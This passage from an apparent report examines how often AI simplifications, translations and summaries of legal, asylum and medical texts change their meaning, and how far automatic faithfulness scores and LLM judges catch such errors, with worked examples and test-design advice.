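| All nine types | 168 | 196 | 141 | 89 |
| Accuracy score (1 to 5) | 3.78 | 4.71 | 4.65 | 4.39 |

Missing exceptions were the most consistent problem. Assuming no explanation was counted more than once, each model left out an exception or limit in 16% to 19% of its explanations. Le calls Grok-1 the safest of the four because it made the fewest errors and stayed close to the source. But it left out exceptions about as often as the others, so choosing a more cautious model would not have solved this problem.

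The accuracy scores did not reflect many of the errors. Claude 3 Opus had the highest score and also the most errors. This may be partly because the score combines four ratings, and completeness counts for 30%. An explanation that left out every exception and got 1 for completeness would still average 3.8 if it got 5 for everything else.

Wrong conclusions in examples were the most common error overall, with 110 cases. A sender can avoid many of these by not asking for an example, or by having a lawyer write one. Le's rates probably overstate the problem for ordinary notices, because the study deliberately used difficult articles. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and law students may have missed errors that practicing lawyers would catch.

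#### Why one overall score is unreliable

Beauchemin and colleagues asked five law students to judge legal meaning with a single score from 1 to 10, and found little agreement among them. The students scored GPT-4 Turbo's simplifications of 297 passages from standard insurance forms in French. They first decided whether each simplification was accurate, imprecise or plainly wrong, which set a range of scores, and then took off a point for each invention, omission, inconsistency or factual mismatch.

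The students' agreement on the final score was only 0.10, close to chance. Two of the students were much stricter than the other three. None of the five saw the whole contract, so each had to guess what the surrounding clauses said, and some may have relied on their knowledge of insurance law. Agreement was too low to calculate a reliable error rate from the scores.

Le's students agreed much more, at 0.72, when they identified specific types of error. The tasks and texts differed too much to credit the method alone, but the contrast is a good reason to ask a lawyer about each item on the checklist instead of asking whether the rewrite is accurate overall. The lawyer also needs the complete document. Under the Quebec instructions, replacing "automobile" with "vehicle" throughout a simplification didn't count as an inconsistency, and only someone who can see how the contract defines both words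 can tell whether the change affects the coverage.

#### Whether readers understand more

Simplified legal texts seem to help readers a little. Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, ran a randomized study with 4,563 people and texts from six fields. In the law part, 806 participants without a legal background read short extracts from five documents, such as housing texts and contracts. They saw the original, a version simplified by Gemini 1.5 Flash, or both, then answered multiple-choice questions. The researchers wrote the questions without seeing the simplified versions.

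People who read the simplified legal texts answered 3.5 percentage points more questions correctly, compared with a gain of 14.6 points for biomedical articles. Their confidence also rose. Across all six fields, readers of the simplified texts still answered only 48.2% of the questions correctly, so a tenant may feel more confident after reading a simplified lease and still misunderstand much of it.

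The researchers split the 806 people into six groups of about 134, so the estimate for law is fairly imprecise. They had also shortened their texts after an early trial, because long ones turned the task into a search for the answer. A real lease is long, and its reader has to find the exception as well as understand it. The study also did not measure how often simplification changed a text's legal meaning. A few questions became harder after simplification, and Guidroz and colleagues could not tell whether chance or distorted information was the cause.

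### Privacy policies, judgments and legal terms

A small change to the wording of a privacy policy can make readers think they have a right that they don't have. *Interpretation Gaps in LLM-Assisted Comprehension of Privacy Documents* (2025) describes several such errors. Models exaggerate a company's duties or users' control over their personal data, and leave out exceptions to the rules on how long the company keeps data. They also confuse what the company does with what its partners do, and so misstate who is bound. Another error is to repeat a policy's reference to a privacy law in a way that suggests the company fully complies with it.

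*Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs* (2025) found similar problems when people asked a model about real policies. Five answers contained invented information. In one, the model told a user that PayPal's anonymization undergoes external audits, which the policy did not mention. In 12 cases the model copied the reassuring tone of the company's marketing. That tone irritated some participants, but a reader would have no similar reason to suspect the invented audit. These figures are counts from users' conversations, not error rates.

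A summary of a judgment can reverse the result of the case, and a model used to check the summary may miss the error. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a test of models on Korean court work, includes a Supreme Court case about a mortgage contract. The court held the contract void because one party lacked the capacity to make decisions, rejected the lower court's reasoning and sent the case back. The model A.X 3.1 Light accepted a summary in which the Supreme Court agreed with the lower court. The summary also described capacity as something like a fixed IQ threshold. Both errors looked plausible because they used ideas that appear in such cases.

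In *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025), a legal expert assessed how well five versions of small models summarized 25 court rulings. Every version's summaries scored significantly below human ones, especially for legal accuracy. Some were versions of Llama 2, released in 2023, so the result is a poor guide to current systems.

One mistranslated legal term can change the legal meaning of an otherwise correct sentence. *Towards English* (2026) tested a model's translations of English legal texts into Mizo, a language of northeastern India. Of 230 passages with legal terms, the model handled the term as professional translators did in 65%. Most differences were over whether to keep the English word or use a Mizo one. In five passages (2%), the model used a Mizo word that changed the legal meaning, such as "troublemaker" for "accused". Readers can tell when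 they don't understand an English word, but the Mizo word for "troublemaker" reads naturally and implies that the person is guilty.

None of these studies measured errors in court forms. They also used different texts and definitions of error, so combining their figures into one error rate for legal rewrites would be misleading.

### Consent through a machine translation

People can also give up a legal right by answering a translated question. In *United States of America v Omar Cruz-Zamora* (2018), the US District Court for the District of Kansas considered whether a driver had validly agreed to a search. In September 2017, a state trooper who spoke no Spanish had stopped Omar Cruz-Zamora, who spoke very limited English. The trooper typed questions into Google Translate on his laptop, and Cruz-Zamora read the Spanish translations on the screen.

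The trooper remembered typing either "Can I search the car" or "Can I search your car". He said Cruz-Zamora answered "yeah, yeah, go". The search turned up about 14 pounds of methamphetamine and cocaine.

Google translated the question as *¿Puedo buscar el auto?* *Buscar* usually means "to look for", and Google Translate turned the Spanish back into English as "Can I find the car?" Two professional interpreters testified that the Spanish was a literal translation but not how a Spanish speaker would ask to search inside a car. One of them counted nine times during the stop when Cruz-Zamora said he did not understand.

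The police had a recording of his answers but no record of the questions or their translations. The court therefore could not tell what he had agreed to. It ruled that the government had not proved clear and voluntary consent, and excluded the drugs from evidence.

The government also argued that the evidence should be admitted because the mistake was Google's. US courts sometimes admit evidence from an unlawful search if the police reasonably relied on someone else's mistake. The government pointed out that someone who speaks no Spanish can't check a translation's accuracy, whether it comes from Google or a live interpreter. The court accepted that an officer might reasonably use Google Translate to ask for a name or a destination, but not to obtain consent to a search that would otherwise be illegal. This distinction is also useful outside police work, because it depends on what the reader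 stands to lose as well as how well the tool translates.

A year earlier, in *Salas Antuna*, a Texas court reached the opposite result, even though the officer also said *puedo buscar*. That officer had first asked in English and pointed to the trunk, and the driver opened it. This response gave the court evidence that the driver understood, which was missing in the Kansas case. A sender who needs a reader's agreement can get similar evidence through teach-back, which means asking the reader to explain the text in their own words.

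In another case, *Ramirez-Mendoza*, Google Translate used a different verb, *registrar*. According to Techdirt's *Court Says Google Translate Isn't Reliable Enough To Determine Consent*, the court was not convinced that the translation conveyed the request, partly because the government offered no evidence that *registrar* means "to search". *Registrar* is an ordinary Spanish word for searching a car or a bag, so the verb may have been translated correctly, but the police could not rely on it without proof.

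In December 2021, a Pennsylvania appeals court also rejected consent obtained through Google Translate. According to The Professional Interpreter's *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (2026), an interpreter's blog post, the app turned one of the driver's answers into a sentence about a bear, a girl and a suitcase. The trooper had professionally translated consent forms in his car but did not use them.

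We cannot tell from these rulings how often machine translation fails, because the cases reached court only after police found something and the drivers challenged the search. A driver who misunderstood the question but had nothing in the car had little reason to sue, and a driver who understood it may never have raised the issue. Translation has improved since 2018, but proving what the reader understood is still a legal problem.

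### Asylum evidence and interview summaries

A translated document can become evidence. In *AA v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, decided on 5 October 2026, the UK's First-tier Tribunal considered a man's asylum claim. A witness, YR, had written a letter to confirm the man's membership of the Muslim Brotherhood. Lee (2026) quotes the judgment at length in *AA v SOSHD*.

The judge noticed that the letter ended with an offer to adapt it "to a formal affidavit format" or use "more neutral wording". A chatbot had evidently added this for its user, and nobody had deleted it. YR first told the tribunal that his daughter had translated the letter. When the judge asked about AI, he said he had written it in Arabic, translated it with ChatGPT, and asked his daughter to compare the two versions.

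Lee reports no difference in meaning between the Arabic and the English. The leftover sentence showed that YR had used a chatbot, but it did not show that the chatbot had mistranslated him. If YR had deleted it, the tribunal might never have asked. A mistranslation elsewhere in the letter would not have left a similar sign.

The judge criticized the solicitors who filed the letter for not noticing the sentence, and found it unfortunate that YR had not signed a statement confirming that his evidence was true. The Home Office's representative argued that YR described more political involvement than the asylum seeker himself did, but not that the use of AI made the letter less credible. So the case doesn't settle how much weight a tribunal should give an AI translation, but it suggests that a witness should keep the original and be able to explain who checked the translation.

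Small differences in wording can matter a great deal in these cases because officials compare a person's accounts for contradictions. A separate appeal to the Upper Tribunal involved a dispute over the name of a ministry in an interview transcript. The Home Office had used the transcript to argue that the man contradicted his written statement, and the first judge agreed. The man then relied on a certified translation to argue that the judge made a mistake of fact. The case is not known to involve machine translation, and neither appeal shows that a machine's error changed the outcome of an asylum claim.

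The evidence about AI summaries of asylum interviews is better. The Home Office uses a tool built on GPT-4o to summarize interview transcripts for officials deciding claims. In its pilot, 9% of the summaries were inaccurate or incomplete, and staff removed them, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026). The group, which campaigns against AI in immigration decisions, based its report on ministers' answers and freedom of information requests. All asylum caseworkers gained access to the tool in April 2026.

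*The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 45 of 203 summaries (22%) failed in later checks. If the Home Office picked those summaries at random, the true failure rate is probably between 17% and 28%. Unlike the court cases, this sample includes summaries that nobody had complained about, so it can be used to estimate a failure rate. But the Home Office has not published its marking form, so it is unclear how many of the failures could have affected a decision. The 9% and 22% may also reflect different standards. Open Rights Group reports that experts checked only 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July.

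Officials read these summaries and could compare them with the transcript, but asylum seekers suffer the consequences of an error. Asylum seekers can correct the record of their interview, but they are not told that AI has summarized it and they never see the summary, so the people most likely to notice a missing threat or a wrong date cannot point it out.

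## How automatic faithfulness scores work

Automatic scores are cheap enough to run on every rewrite, while few hospitals could have a translator grade every discharge letter. Most are a single number, and a sender who relies on it needs to know which texts the software compared and which errors would have lowered the score.

### Word overlap

The oldest scores count the words that two texts share. For a translation, they usually compare the output with a reference, which is a professional's translation of the same text. Suppose the reference reads "Do not stop taking the tablets without asking your doctor". If the output drops "not", all nine of its words appear in the reference, so its word precision is 9/9. It contains nine of the reference's ten words, so its recall is 9/10. F1 combines the two:

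$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.9}{1.9} \approx 0.95$$

The table compares this output with a harmless paraphrase.

| Output | Precision | Recall | F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do stop taking the tablets without asking your doctor | 9/9 | 9/10 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Ask your doctor before you stop taking the tablets | 6/9 | 6/10 | 0.63 | 0.32 |

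The first output tells patients to do what the doctor warned against, but it scores far higher than the second, which is safe to send. BLEU, in the last column, counts runs of one to four words that match the reference and penalizes outputs that are shorter than the reference. Another common score, chrF, counts matching runs of characters, so "ask" gets some credit for resembling "asking". Neither score gives "not" more weight than any other word.

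Overlap scores require a reference translation, but a hospital has none for a letter that a doctor has just written, and if it had one, it would not need a machine translation. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing translation systems on texts that professionals have already translated. Marturi and Elwazzan (2025) point out in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Scientific Text Simplification using Ensemble Approaches* that human-written reference simplifications are also subjective. Comparing a simplification with its source avoids this problem, but a model can then get a perfect score by copying the source.

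### Similarity of learned representations

A language model can represent each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, in which words with similar uses get similar numbers. Cosine similarity compares two embeddings and is 1 when they point in the same direction. BERTScore uses it to match words that aren't identical, such as "doctor" and "physician". For each word $y_i$ in the output, it finds the most similar word $r_j$ in the reference, then averages the results over the output's $n$ words:

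$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j \cos(y_i, r_j)$$

Recall does the same in the other direction, starting from the words of the reference.

BERTScore scores paraphrases more fairly than word overlap does, but a missing "not" still has little effect. Suppose nine of the reference's ten words match words in the output with a similarity of 0.98, and the closest match for the tenth, "not", is "without" at 0.60. Recall is then (9 × 0.98 + 0.60) / 10, or about 0.94. YiSi-1, a similar score, gives rare words more weight, which should help with drug names, but "not" is so common that it would count for even less.

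Software can also compare embeddings of whole passages, which doesn't require a reference. Marturi and Elwazzan split each scientific abstract into overlapping passages of 100 words, then looked for the passage most similar to each simplified sentence. Low similarity can reveal a sentence unrelated to the source. It is much less likely to reveal a reversed instruction, because "stop the tablets" and "do not stop the tablets" are about the same thing.

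### Entailment, and why direction matters

One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. Entailment models estimate whether a text supports a claim, contradicts it or does neither. They can catch a missing "not" because "do stop" contradicts "do not stop", no matter how many words the sentences share.

The result depends on whether the rewrite is checked against the original or the original against the rewrite. In this invented example, a clinic's instructions after eye surgery contain four facts, and the rewrite keeps three and adds one that isn't in the original.

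| Claim | Source | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Use the drops four times a day | Yes | Yes |
| Wear the eye shield at night | Yes | Yes |
| Do not rub the eye | Yes | Yes |
| Call the clinic if your sight gets worse | Yes | Missing |
| You can drive tomorrow | No | Added |

Checking the rewrite's claims against the source gives 3/4 because the rewrite invented the permission to drive. Checking the source's claims against the rewrite also gives 3/4, because the rewrite left out the warning. The first check would give 3/3 to a rewrite that left out the warning but added nothing, and the second would give 4/4 to one that kept all four facts but added the permission to drive. A sender therefore needs both checks, and should look at the unsupported claims as well as the scores.

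A one-way entailment check can also pass a rewrite that weakens an instruction. Suppose the source says "Do not drive for 24 hours" and the rewrite says "Do not drive for 12 hours". By strict logic the source entails the rewrite, because anyone who obeys the first instruction also obeys the second, but a patient who reads only the rewrite may drive too soon. Checking in the reverse direction catches the error, because the 12-hour instruction doesn't entail the 24-hour one.

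Marturi and Elwazzan's entailment model compared each sentence with one passage at a time and kept the strongest support it found. A correct sentence that combines facts from two distant passages of a long document might not be fully supported by either one, so the model would wrongly flag it as unfaithful.

### Trained quality estimation

Quality estimation scores a translation using only the source and the translation itself, so a hospital can use it on a new letter that has no reference translation. The software learns from translations that people have rated. CometKiwi, for example, encodes the source and the translation as embeddings and predicts the rating a person would give. A related score, COMET-22, also uses a reference translation.

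*MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google trained MetricX-25, a recent score of this kind, on human ratings of translations. The ratings came from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, where researchers test translation systems and the scores used to judge them. Many were ratings from 0 to 100, mostly by non-experts. Others came from professional translators, who marked each error. A minor error usually counted as 1 point and a major error as 5.

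The team first trained Gemma 3, an existing language model, on the 0–100 ratings. It then trained the model on a mixture of both kinds of rating, labeling each example so that the model could learn to predict either. Some examples included a reference and others did not, so the finished model works with or without one. The team also added artificial bad translations, including some with missing or extra content and some that were fluent but unrelated to the source, because the rated translations contained too few of these for the model to learn from.

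A trained score can therefore detect many kinds of error, but it reflects the priorities of the ratings it was trained on. Under the 1-and-5 system, five awkward phrases count as much as one reversed instruction. WMT (2026) uses different weights, subtracting 10 points from 100 for each major error marked and 2.5 for each minor one. The invented Spanish translation that told a patient to keep taking apixaban contains one major error, so it would score 90. The eye-surgery rewrite has two and would score 80.

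A sender who accepted everything above 85 would send the Spanish translation. A new WMT task, in which systems have to identify error-free passages without a reference, has a stricter standard. A passage counts as error-free only if human annotators gave it at least 85 and marked no errors.

Scores also use different scales. MetricX-24, an earlier version of Google's score, runs from 0 for a perfect translation to 25 for the worst, according to *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026). A hospital that reviewed its lowest-scoring letters first would therefore start with the translations rated best.

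Some trained models also mark the errors they find. GemSpanEval, the other model from Juraska and colleagues, lists each error with its severity and category. An omission leaves nothing in the translation to mark, so GemSpanEval marks the missing words in the source. WMT's error-marking task covers only the translation and uses a separate field to record whether something is missing.

#### Scores that never compare the texts

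A trained score can learn shortcuts, such as associating clumsy wording with low ratings. To check for this, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) included a score that used only the translation. In languages with reference translations, it agreed with human ratings slightly better than CometKiwi-22, which uses both the source and the translation. A score can therefore partly predict human ratings without using the source.

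Marturi and Elwazzan's results show a similar problem. Their classifier identified 98% of the sentences in the target category without using the source, while the entailment model, which did use it, identified 31%. But their figures imply that about nine in ten test sentences belonged to that category, so a program that put every sentence there would have done about as well as the classifier. Before relying on a score, a sender should ask how it compares with the score of such a simple rule.

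### Question answering and AskQE

Another approach is to ask the same questions of both texts and compare the answers. For summaries, researchers usually write the questions from the summary and check whether the source gives the same answers, which exposes invented or altered content. Questions written from the source can expose omissions.

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *ASKQE*, developed a version for senders who can't read the translation. It works in five steps:

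1. GPT-4o breaks a source sentence into short facts, and an entailment model removes any that contradict the sentence. About three facts usually remain.
2. Llama 3 70B uses the sentence and the facts to write questions, also about three per sentence.
3. The same model answers the questions from the source.
4. Google Translate translates the output back into English, and Llama answers the questions again from this backtranslation.
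5. The software measures how similar each pair of answers is and averages the results.

If there are $N$ questions, and $D$ measures the similarity of two answers, the score is:

$$\text{AskQE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} D\left(a_i^{\text{source}},\, a_i^{\text{backtranslation}}\right)$$

$D$ can be the F1 score for shared words, exact match, or the similarity of the answers' embeddings. The table uses word F1 for the invented apixaban translation.

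| Question | Answer from the source | Answer from the backtranslation | Word F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What should the patient do with apixaban after the procedure? | Hold it | Keep taking it | 0.4 |
| For how long? | 48 hours | 48 hours | 1 |
| What dose should the patient take after that? | 5 mg twice daily | 5 mg twice daily | 1 |
| What should delay that dose? | A bleeding wound | A bleeding wound | 1 |

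The average of 0.85 looks reassuring because three correct answers outweigh the reversed instruction. A sender can learn more from the individual answers than from the average, because the first row shows the reversal.

#### Planted errors

To test the method, Ki and colleagues built a dataset called CONTRATICO from English texts about COVID-19 and their professional translations into Spanish, French, Hindi, Tagalog and Chinese. They used GPT-4o to add eight kinds of error to the translations. The examples below come from the instructions given to GPT-4o, translated into English where necessary. The last column gives AskQE's average word F1 across the five languages.

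| Planted error | Example | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling | One or two misspelled words | Minor | 0.840 |
| Word order | "Secretarial or clinical staff" becomes "clinical or secretarial staff" | Minor | 0.820 |
| Synonym | "Clinical staff" becomes "medical staff" | Minor | 0.816 |
| Intensifier | "Fever" becomes "high fever" | Minor | 0.812 |
| Expansion without new meaning | "Examination" becomes "medical examination" | Minor | 0.814 |
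| Expansion with new meaning | Muscle pain joins a list of common symptoms | Critical | 0.809 |
| Omission | Research on "a vaccine or a specific antiviral treatment" loses the vaccine | Critical | 0.746 |
| Alteration | "Recommended" becomes "did not recommend" | Critical | 0.475 |

These scores come from a test of the fact-filtering step. The main results differ slightly, averaging 0.815 for spelling errors and 0.496 for altered meanings, but the gap is large in both sets of results. AskQE is clearly good at detecting altered meanings in this dataset.

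Adding new meaning, however, lowered the score only to 0.809, almost the same as the 0.814 for a harmless expansion. As in tests with human readers, questions written from the source don't cover additions, so AskQE would probably miss an invented permission to drive unless it changed the answer to one of those questions.

The severity labels also describe the type of edit, not its consequences. Changing "fever" to "high fever" counts as minor, but it could lead a patient with a mild fever not to call the doctor. One expansion listed as harmless changes "the patient" to "the adult patient" in an instruction not to come to the clinic. A parent could reasonably conclude that the instruction doesn't apply to a child.

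#### Real translation errors

Ki and colleagues then used BioMQM, a collection of biomedical translations in which professional translators had marked real errors. Average word F1 fell as the worst error in a passage became more severe, from 0.736 for neutral to 0.720 for minor, 0.700 for major and 0.688 for critical. The difference between neutral and critical was only 0.048, compared with 0.319 between spelling errors and altered meanings in the data with planted errors. With averages this close, it is hard to tell from the score alone whether a passage contains a critical error.

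The version of AskQE that compared answers by their embeddings agreed best with the translators' ratings, with a Kendall's tau of 0.265. Tau is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. Ignoring ties, 0.265 means AskQE and the translators ranked about 63% of pairs of passages in the same order. This agreement was modest, though slightly better than that of the other scores in the comparison.

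The researchers also simulated decisions about whether to accept each translation. The correct decision was to accept translations with only neutral or minor errors and reject the rest. Decisions based on AskQE with word F1 were correct 75.75% of the time, compared with 68.85% for a score that directly compared the source with the backtranslation and 63.77% for xCOMET, a trained score.

AskQE's lead may be weak evidence that it can catch bad translations. Another rule in the same test rejected a translation only if more than five answers differed. With about 3.4 questions per passage, that rule must have accepted nearly everything, yet it was right 74.19% of the time. Accuracy includes correct decisions to accept good translations, and most of the translations were apparently good. A hospital would also need to know how many of the dangerous translations the score rejected.

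#### Errors that backtranslation adds or hides

A bad backtranslation can make a correct translation look wrong. Ki and colleagues argue that the worst likely result is excessive caution, because a good translation system should rarely hide an error when it translates the text back. But a sender who sees too many false alarms may start to ignore them.

But backtranslation can hide errors too. *Mantenga*, the wrong verb in the apixaban translation, can mean "hold" in other contexts, such as holding down a button, so backtranslation could turn it back into "hold". The English texts would then match, and every question would get the right answer even though the patient received the wrong instruction.

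The researchers asked GPT-4 whether each planted critical error was still identifiable in the backtranslation. On average, about 12% of the additions, 13% of the omissions and 10% of the altered meanings were no longer identifiable. For Tagalog, the figure for omissions was 17%. These figures depend on GPT-4's judgment, but they suggest that a matching backtranslation is not enough reason to approve the translation of an important instruction.

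Ki and colleagues also tried answering the questions directly from the foreign-language translation. This avoids backtranslation errors, but in every language it was worse at separating minor errors from critical ones.

### LLM judges with error checklists

An LLM judge can compare the source and the rewrite directly, as the judge that measured changes in certainty did. The simplest prompt asks for one overall score. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) used this prompt with GPT-5.4 to keep costs down, and did not ask the model to list errors or justify its score. A single score suits a company sorting thousands of translations, but a nurse who received a low score would not know which sentence to check.

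The sender can do more with a list of errors than with a score alone. GEMBA-v2 prompts the model to mark errors before it gives a score from 0 to 100. TransRubric, which Tencent introduced in *Hy-MT3* (2026), has the model check a translation against a list of possible problems, such as missing content, inaccuracies and wrong terminology. The model records the type and severity of each problem it finds, then gives a score. TransRubric can be used with or without a reference translation.

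A checklist covers both directions of the entailment check only if it includes a question for each. "Does the source support every claim in the rewrite?" would catch the permission to drive, and "Does the rewrite include every warning in the source?" would catch the missing instruction to call the clinic. A sender can add questions about doses, deadlines or hedges without training a new model.

Sheth, Jonke and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition*, had a model write a checklist by naming broad concepts, such as accuracy and consistency, and then writing questions for each. A judge model scored a text from 1 to 10 on every question, and the software averaged the scores for each concept. A small neural network, trained on human verdicts about English texts, then used the averages to classify the text as faithful or unfaithful.

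The same checklist and network also worked on other languages. On news summaries in eight languages, their balanced accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 70.1% when the judge simply gave a verdict. Balanced accuracy gives faithful and unfaithful texts equal weight, so accepting every text would score 50%. In Burmese, however, the simple verdict did better, at 70.2% against 67.7%.

Judges can also give different answers when run again on the same text. *Hy-MT3* reports that TransRubric's scores for a translation typically varied by 3.3 points over ten runs, while the scores of ten human annotators varied by 15.6 (both are average standard deviations). The comparison favors the software because it sets repeated runs of the same models against ten different people. Consistent scores can also be wrong, since a model may overlook the same omission every time.

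### Scores in current use

These are some of the main scores from the 2025 and 2026 WMT comparisons:

| Score | Method | Uses the source | Uses a reference | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU, chrF | Overlap | No | Yes | Score |
| BERTScore, YiSi-1 | Embeddings | No | Yes | Score |
| COMET-22 | Trained on ratings | Yes | Yes | Score |
| CometKiwi-22 | Trained on ratings | Yes | No | Score |
| MetricX-25 | Trained on ratings | Yes | Optional | Score |
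| xCOMET | Trained on ratings | Yes | Optional | Score and marked errors |
| GEMBA-v2 | LLM judge | Yes | No | Score and marked errors |

According to *REBEAL* (2026), researchers still widely use chrF and BERTScore to compare translation systems, even though newer scores have overtaken them. For its 2026 comparison, WMT (2026) planned to run the older scores BLEU, chrF, BERTScore, YiSi-1 and COMET-22 alongside four general-purpose language models, including Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra.

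In 2025, professionals wrote WMT's reference translations from scratch. For 2026, WMT instead used machine translations that people had corrected, or that software had generated and selected. If a reference contains an error, a score that relies on it can penalize a correct translation. CometKiwi and other scores that use no reference avoid this problem.

LLM judges have improved quickly. Lavie and colleagues report that in 2025 these judges were best at ranking whole translation systems, but YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore agreed better with human ratings of individual passages. *Hy-MT3* reproduces the official 2026 results, in which judges built on Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol did better than the older scores at both tasks. The Gemini judge's average agreement with human ratings was 0.830, compared with 0.746 for chrF and 0.575 for CometKiwi-22.

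The choice of model matters, since a judge built on the older Llama 3.3 70B reached only 0.697, below chrF. For a hospital without a reference translation, these results support using a recent LLM judge rather than CometKiwi-22. They don't show how well such a judge would detect a missing warning in a discharge letter, because the ratings measured overall translation quality.

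## Testing automatic scores against known errors

An automatic score can agree well with experts' overall ratings and still be high for a letter with one reversed instruction. To find out how many such letters would pass, a hospital has to test the score on rewrites whose errors are already known.

### Building the test

The best errors to start with are those the hospital's own system has made. Experts who haven't seen the scores compare a random sample of rewrites with their sources, mark every error and rate its severity. The sample has to include rewrites that passed the automatic scoring. *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* used a Mistral model to score 103 summaries for faithfulness, and the researchers checked by hand the 23 that scored below 1.0. Such a check can show whether the low scores were justified, but not how many errors the model missed in the other 80.

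Harmful errors are usually rare, so an affordable sample may contain only a handful. The hospital can add more by making single changes to rewrites that the experts found correct. These invented changes are to the instruction "Hold apixaban for 48 hours after the procedure, then resume 5 mg twice daily unless the wound is still bleeding":

| Planted change | Severity | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
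| "48 hours" becomes "two days" | None | No alert |
| "5 mg twice daily" becomes "your usual dose" | Minor, if the pill bottle gives the dose | Low-priority alert |
| "Unless the wound is still bleeding" disappears | Severe | Alert |
| "5 mg" becomes "50 mg" | Severe | Alert |

The harmless change matters as much as the others because it shows whether the score raises false alarms. Stenzl, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries*, had GPT-4o alter facts from summaries of prostate cancer research to make subtle, moderate and contradictory errors. A panel of models gave lower scores as the changes became more severe, and mostly rejected the contradictory facts. A working score should do this, but these levels describe how far a statement departs from the original. Turning 5 mg into 50 mg adds a single character,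 and a score that overlooks subtle changes could easily miss it. A doctor should therefore rate severity by what the patient might do, not by how much the text changed.

The hospital should also report planted and real errors separately. AskQE, for example, separated planted errors clearly but real ones only slightly.

### How many alerts are right

Suppose a hospital checks 1,000 sentences, of which 20 contain a harmful error. The score flags 80% of those 20 and wrongly flags 5% of the rest.

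| | Harmful | Not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| No alert | 4 | 931 | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The share of alerts that are right is:

$$\frac{0.80 \times 20}{0.80 \times 20 + 0.05 \times 980} = \frac{16}{65} \approx 25\%$$

The score correctly passes 95% of the harmless sentences, but three out of four alerts are false because harmless sentences outnumber harmful ones 49 to 1. The score is still useful, since a nurse can find 16 of the 20 errors by reading 65 sentences instead of 1,000. But it misses the other four errors, which are sent out, perhaps to four different patients.

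If two sentences in 1,000 were harmful, about 3% of the alerts would be right, and staff might soon stop reading them. If 20 in 1,000 were harmful, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 1.6% for half the alerts to be right.

Accuracy alone is misleading here. The score classifies about 947 of the 1,000 sentences correctly, or 94.7%, but a program that never raised an alert would classify about 980 correctly. A vendor should therefore state how many harmful errors the score detects and how many false alarms it raises, as well as its accuracy.

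The test also needs enough harmful errors. If a score detects 16 of 20, its true detection rate could plausibly be between 58% and 92%. If it detects 160 of 200, the plausible range narrows to 74–85%.

### Good rankings, missed sentences

A score can identify the safer of two systems even if it misses many errors. Suppose system A makes harmful errors in 20 of every 1,000 sentences and system B in 60. A score that flags half of those sentences, and 5% of the rest, would flag 59 sentences for A and 77 for B. It would rank the systems correctly but miss 10 of A's harmful sentences and 30 of B's. A hospital could use it to choose a system, but not to decide whether a particular letter is safe to send.

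This difference also appears in tests on real summaries. *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (2025) introduces FAITH, a score that checks medical statements against a database of linked facts. On the 345 trial summaries in FactPICO, it ranked Alpaca, GPT-4 and Llama 2 in the same order as the experts. Its correlation with the expert judgments was 0.61, the highest of the scores compared, but still low enough that FAITH could be badly wrong about some summaries.

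### FaReBio and the judges of 2024

*Understanding Faithfulness and Reasoning of Large Language Models on Plain Biomedical Summaries* (Fang, Dai and Karimi, 2024) provides a useful test set for plain-language medical text. Seven models each summarized 25 biomedical articles, producing 175 summaries with 1,445 sentences. Two doctors decided whether the source supported each sentence, and they highlighted the evidence. The work took about 110 hours and cost $5,500, or almost $4 a sentence.

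The doctors marked 11% of the sentences as unfaithful. The table compares several checkers with the doctors' labels. The last column is calculated from the other figures and is approximate.

| Checker | Method | Unfaithful sentences flagged | All sentences flagged | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | LLM judge | 40% | 12% | 37% |
| Claude 3 | LLM judge | 38% | 9% | 46% |
| Gemini 1.5 | LLM judge | 17% | 4% | 47% |
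| Llama 3 | LLM judge | 9% | 6% | 17% |
| AlignScore | Trained score | 21% | 8% | 29% |
| QAFactEval | Question answering | 91% | 61% | 16% |
| QuestEval | Question answering | 99% | 97% | 11% |

The LLM judges missed at least 60% of the unfaithful sentences. QuestEval found nearly all of them, but only by flagging almost every sentence. GPT-4 agreed with the doctors on 86% of the sentences, but accepting every sentence would have produced 89% agreement.

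Asking the judges to cite supporting sentences from the source raised Llama 3's detection rate from 9% to 17% but lowered GPT-4's from 40% to 23%. A hospital that changes its judge's prompt should therefore repeat the test, even if the new prompt seems more careful.

The doctors' labels are not perfect either. Before dividing the work, they both labeled the same 34 sentences and agreed on 94% of them. But they found only about two unfaithful sentences in that set, so most of this agreement was on easy cases. Their agreement score was 0.48 after correcting for chance.

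### What newer judges achieve

GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 appear to be the newest judges tested on FaReBio, but *ReLay* tested a newer model, GPT-5.2, on similar texts. GPT-5.2 judged whether abstracts supported the claims in plain-language summaries. It agreed with the majority of three medical annotators on 90.9% of 77 claims, while pairs of annotators agreed with each other on 86% to 90%. This is encouraging, but if most of the claims were supported, a judge that accepted every claim could have done almost as well, as it would have on FaReBio.

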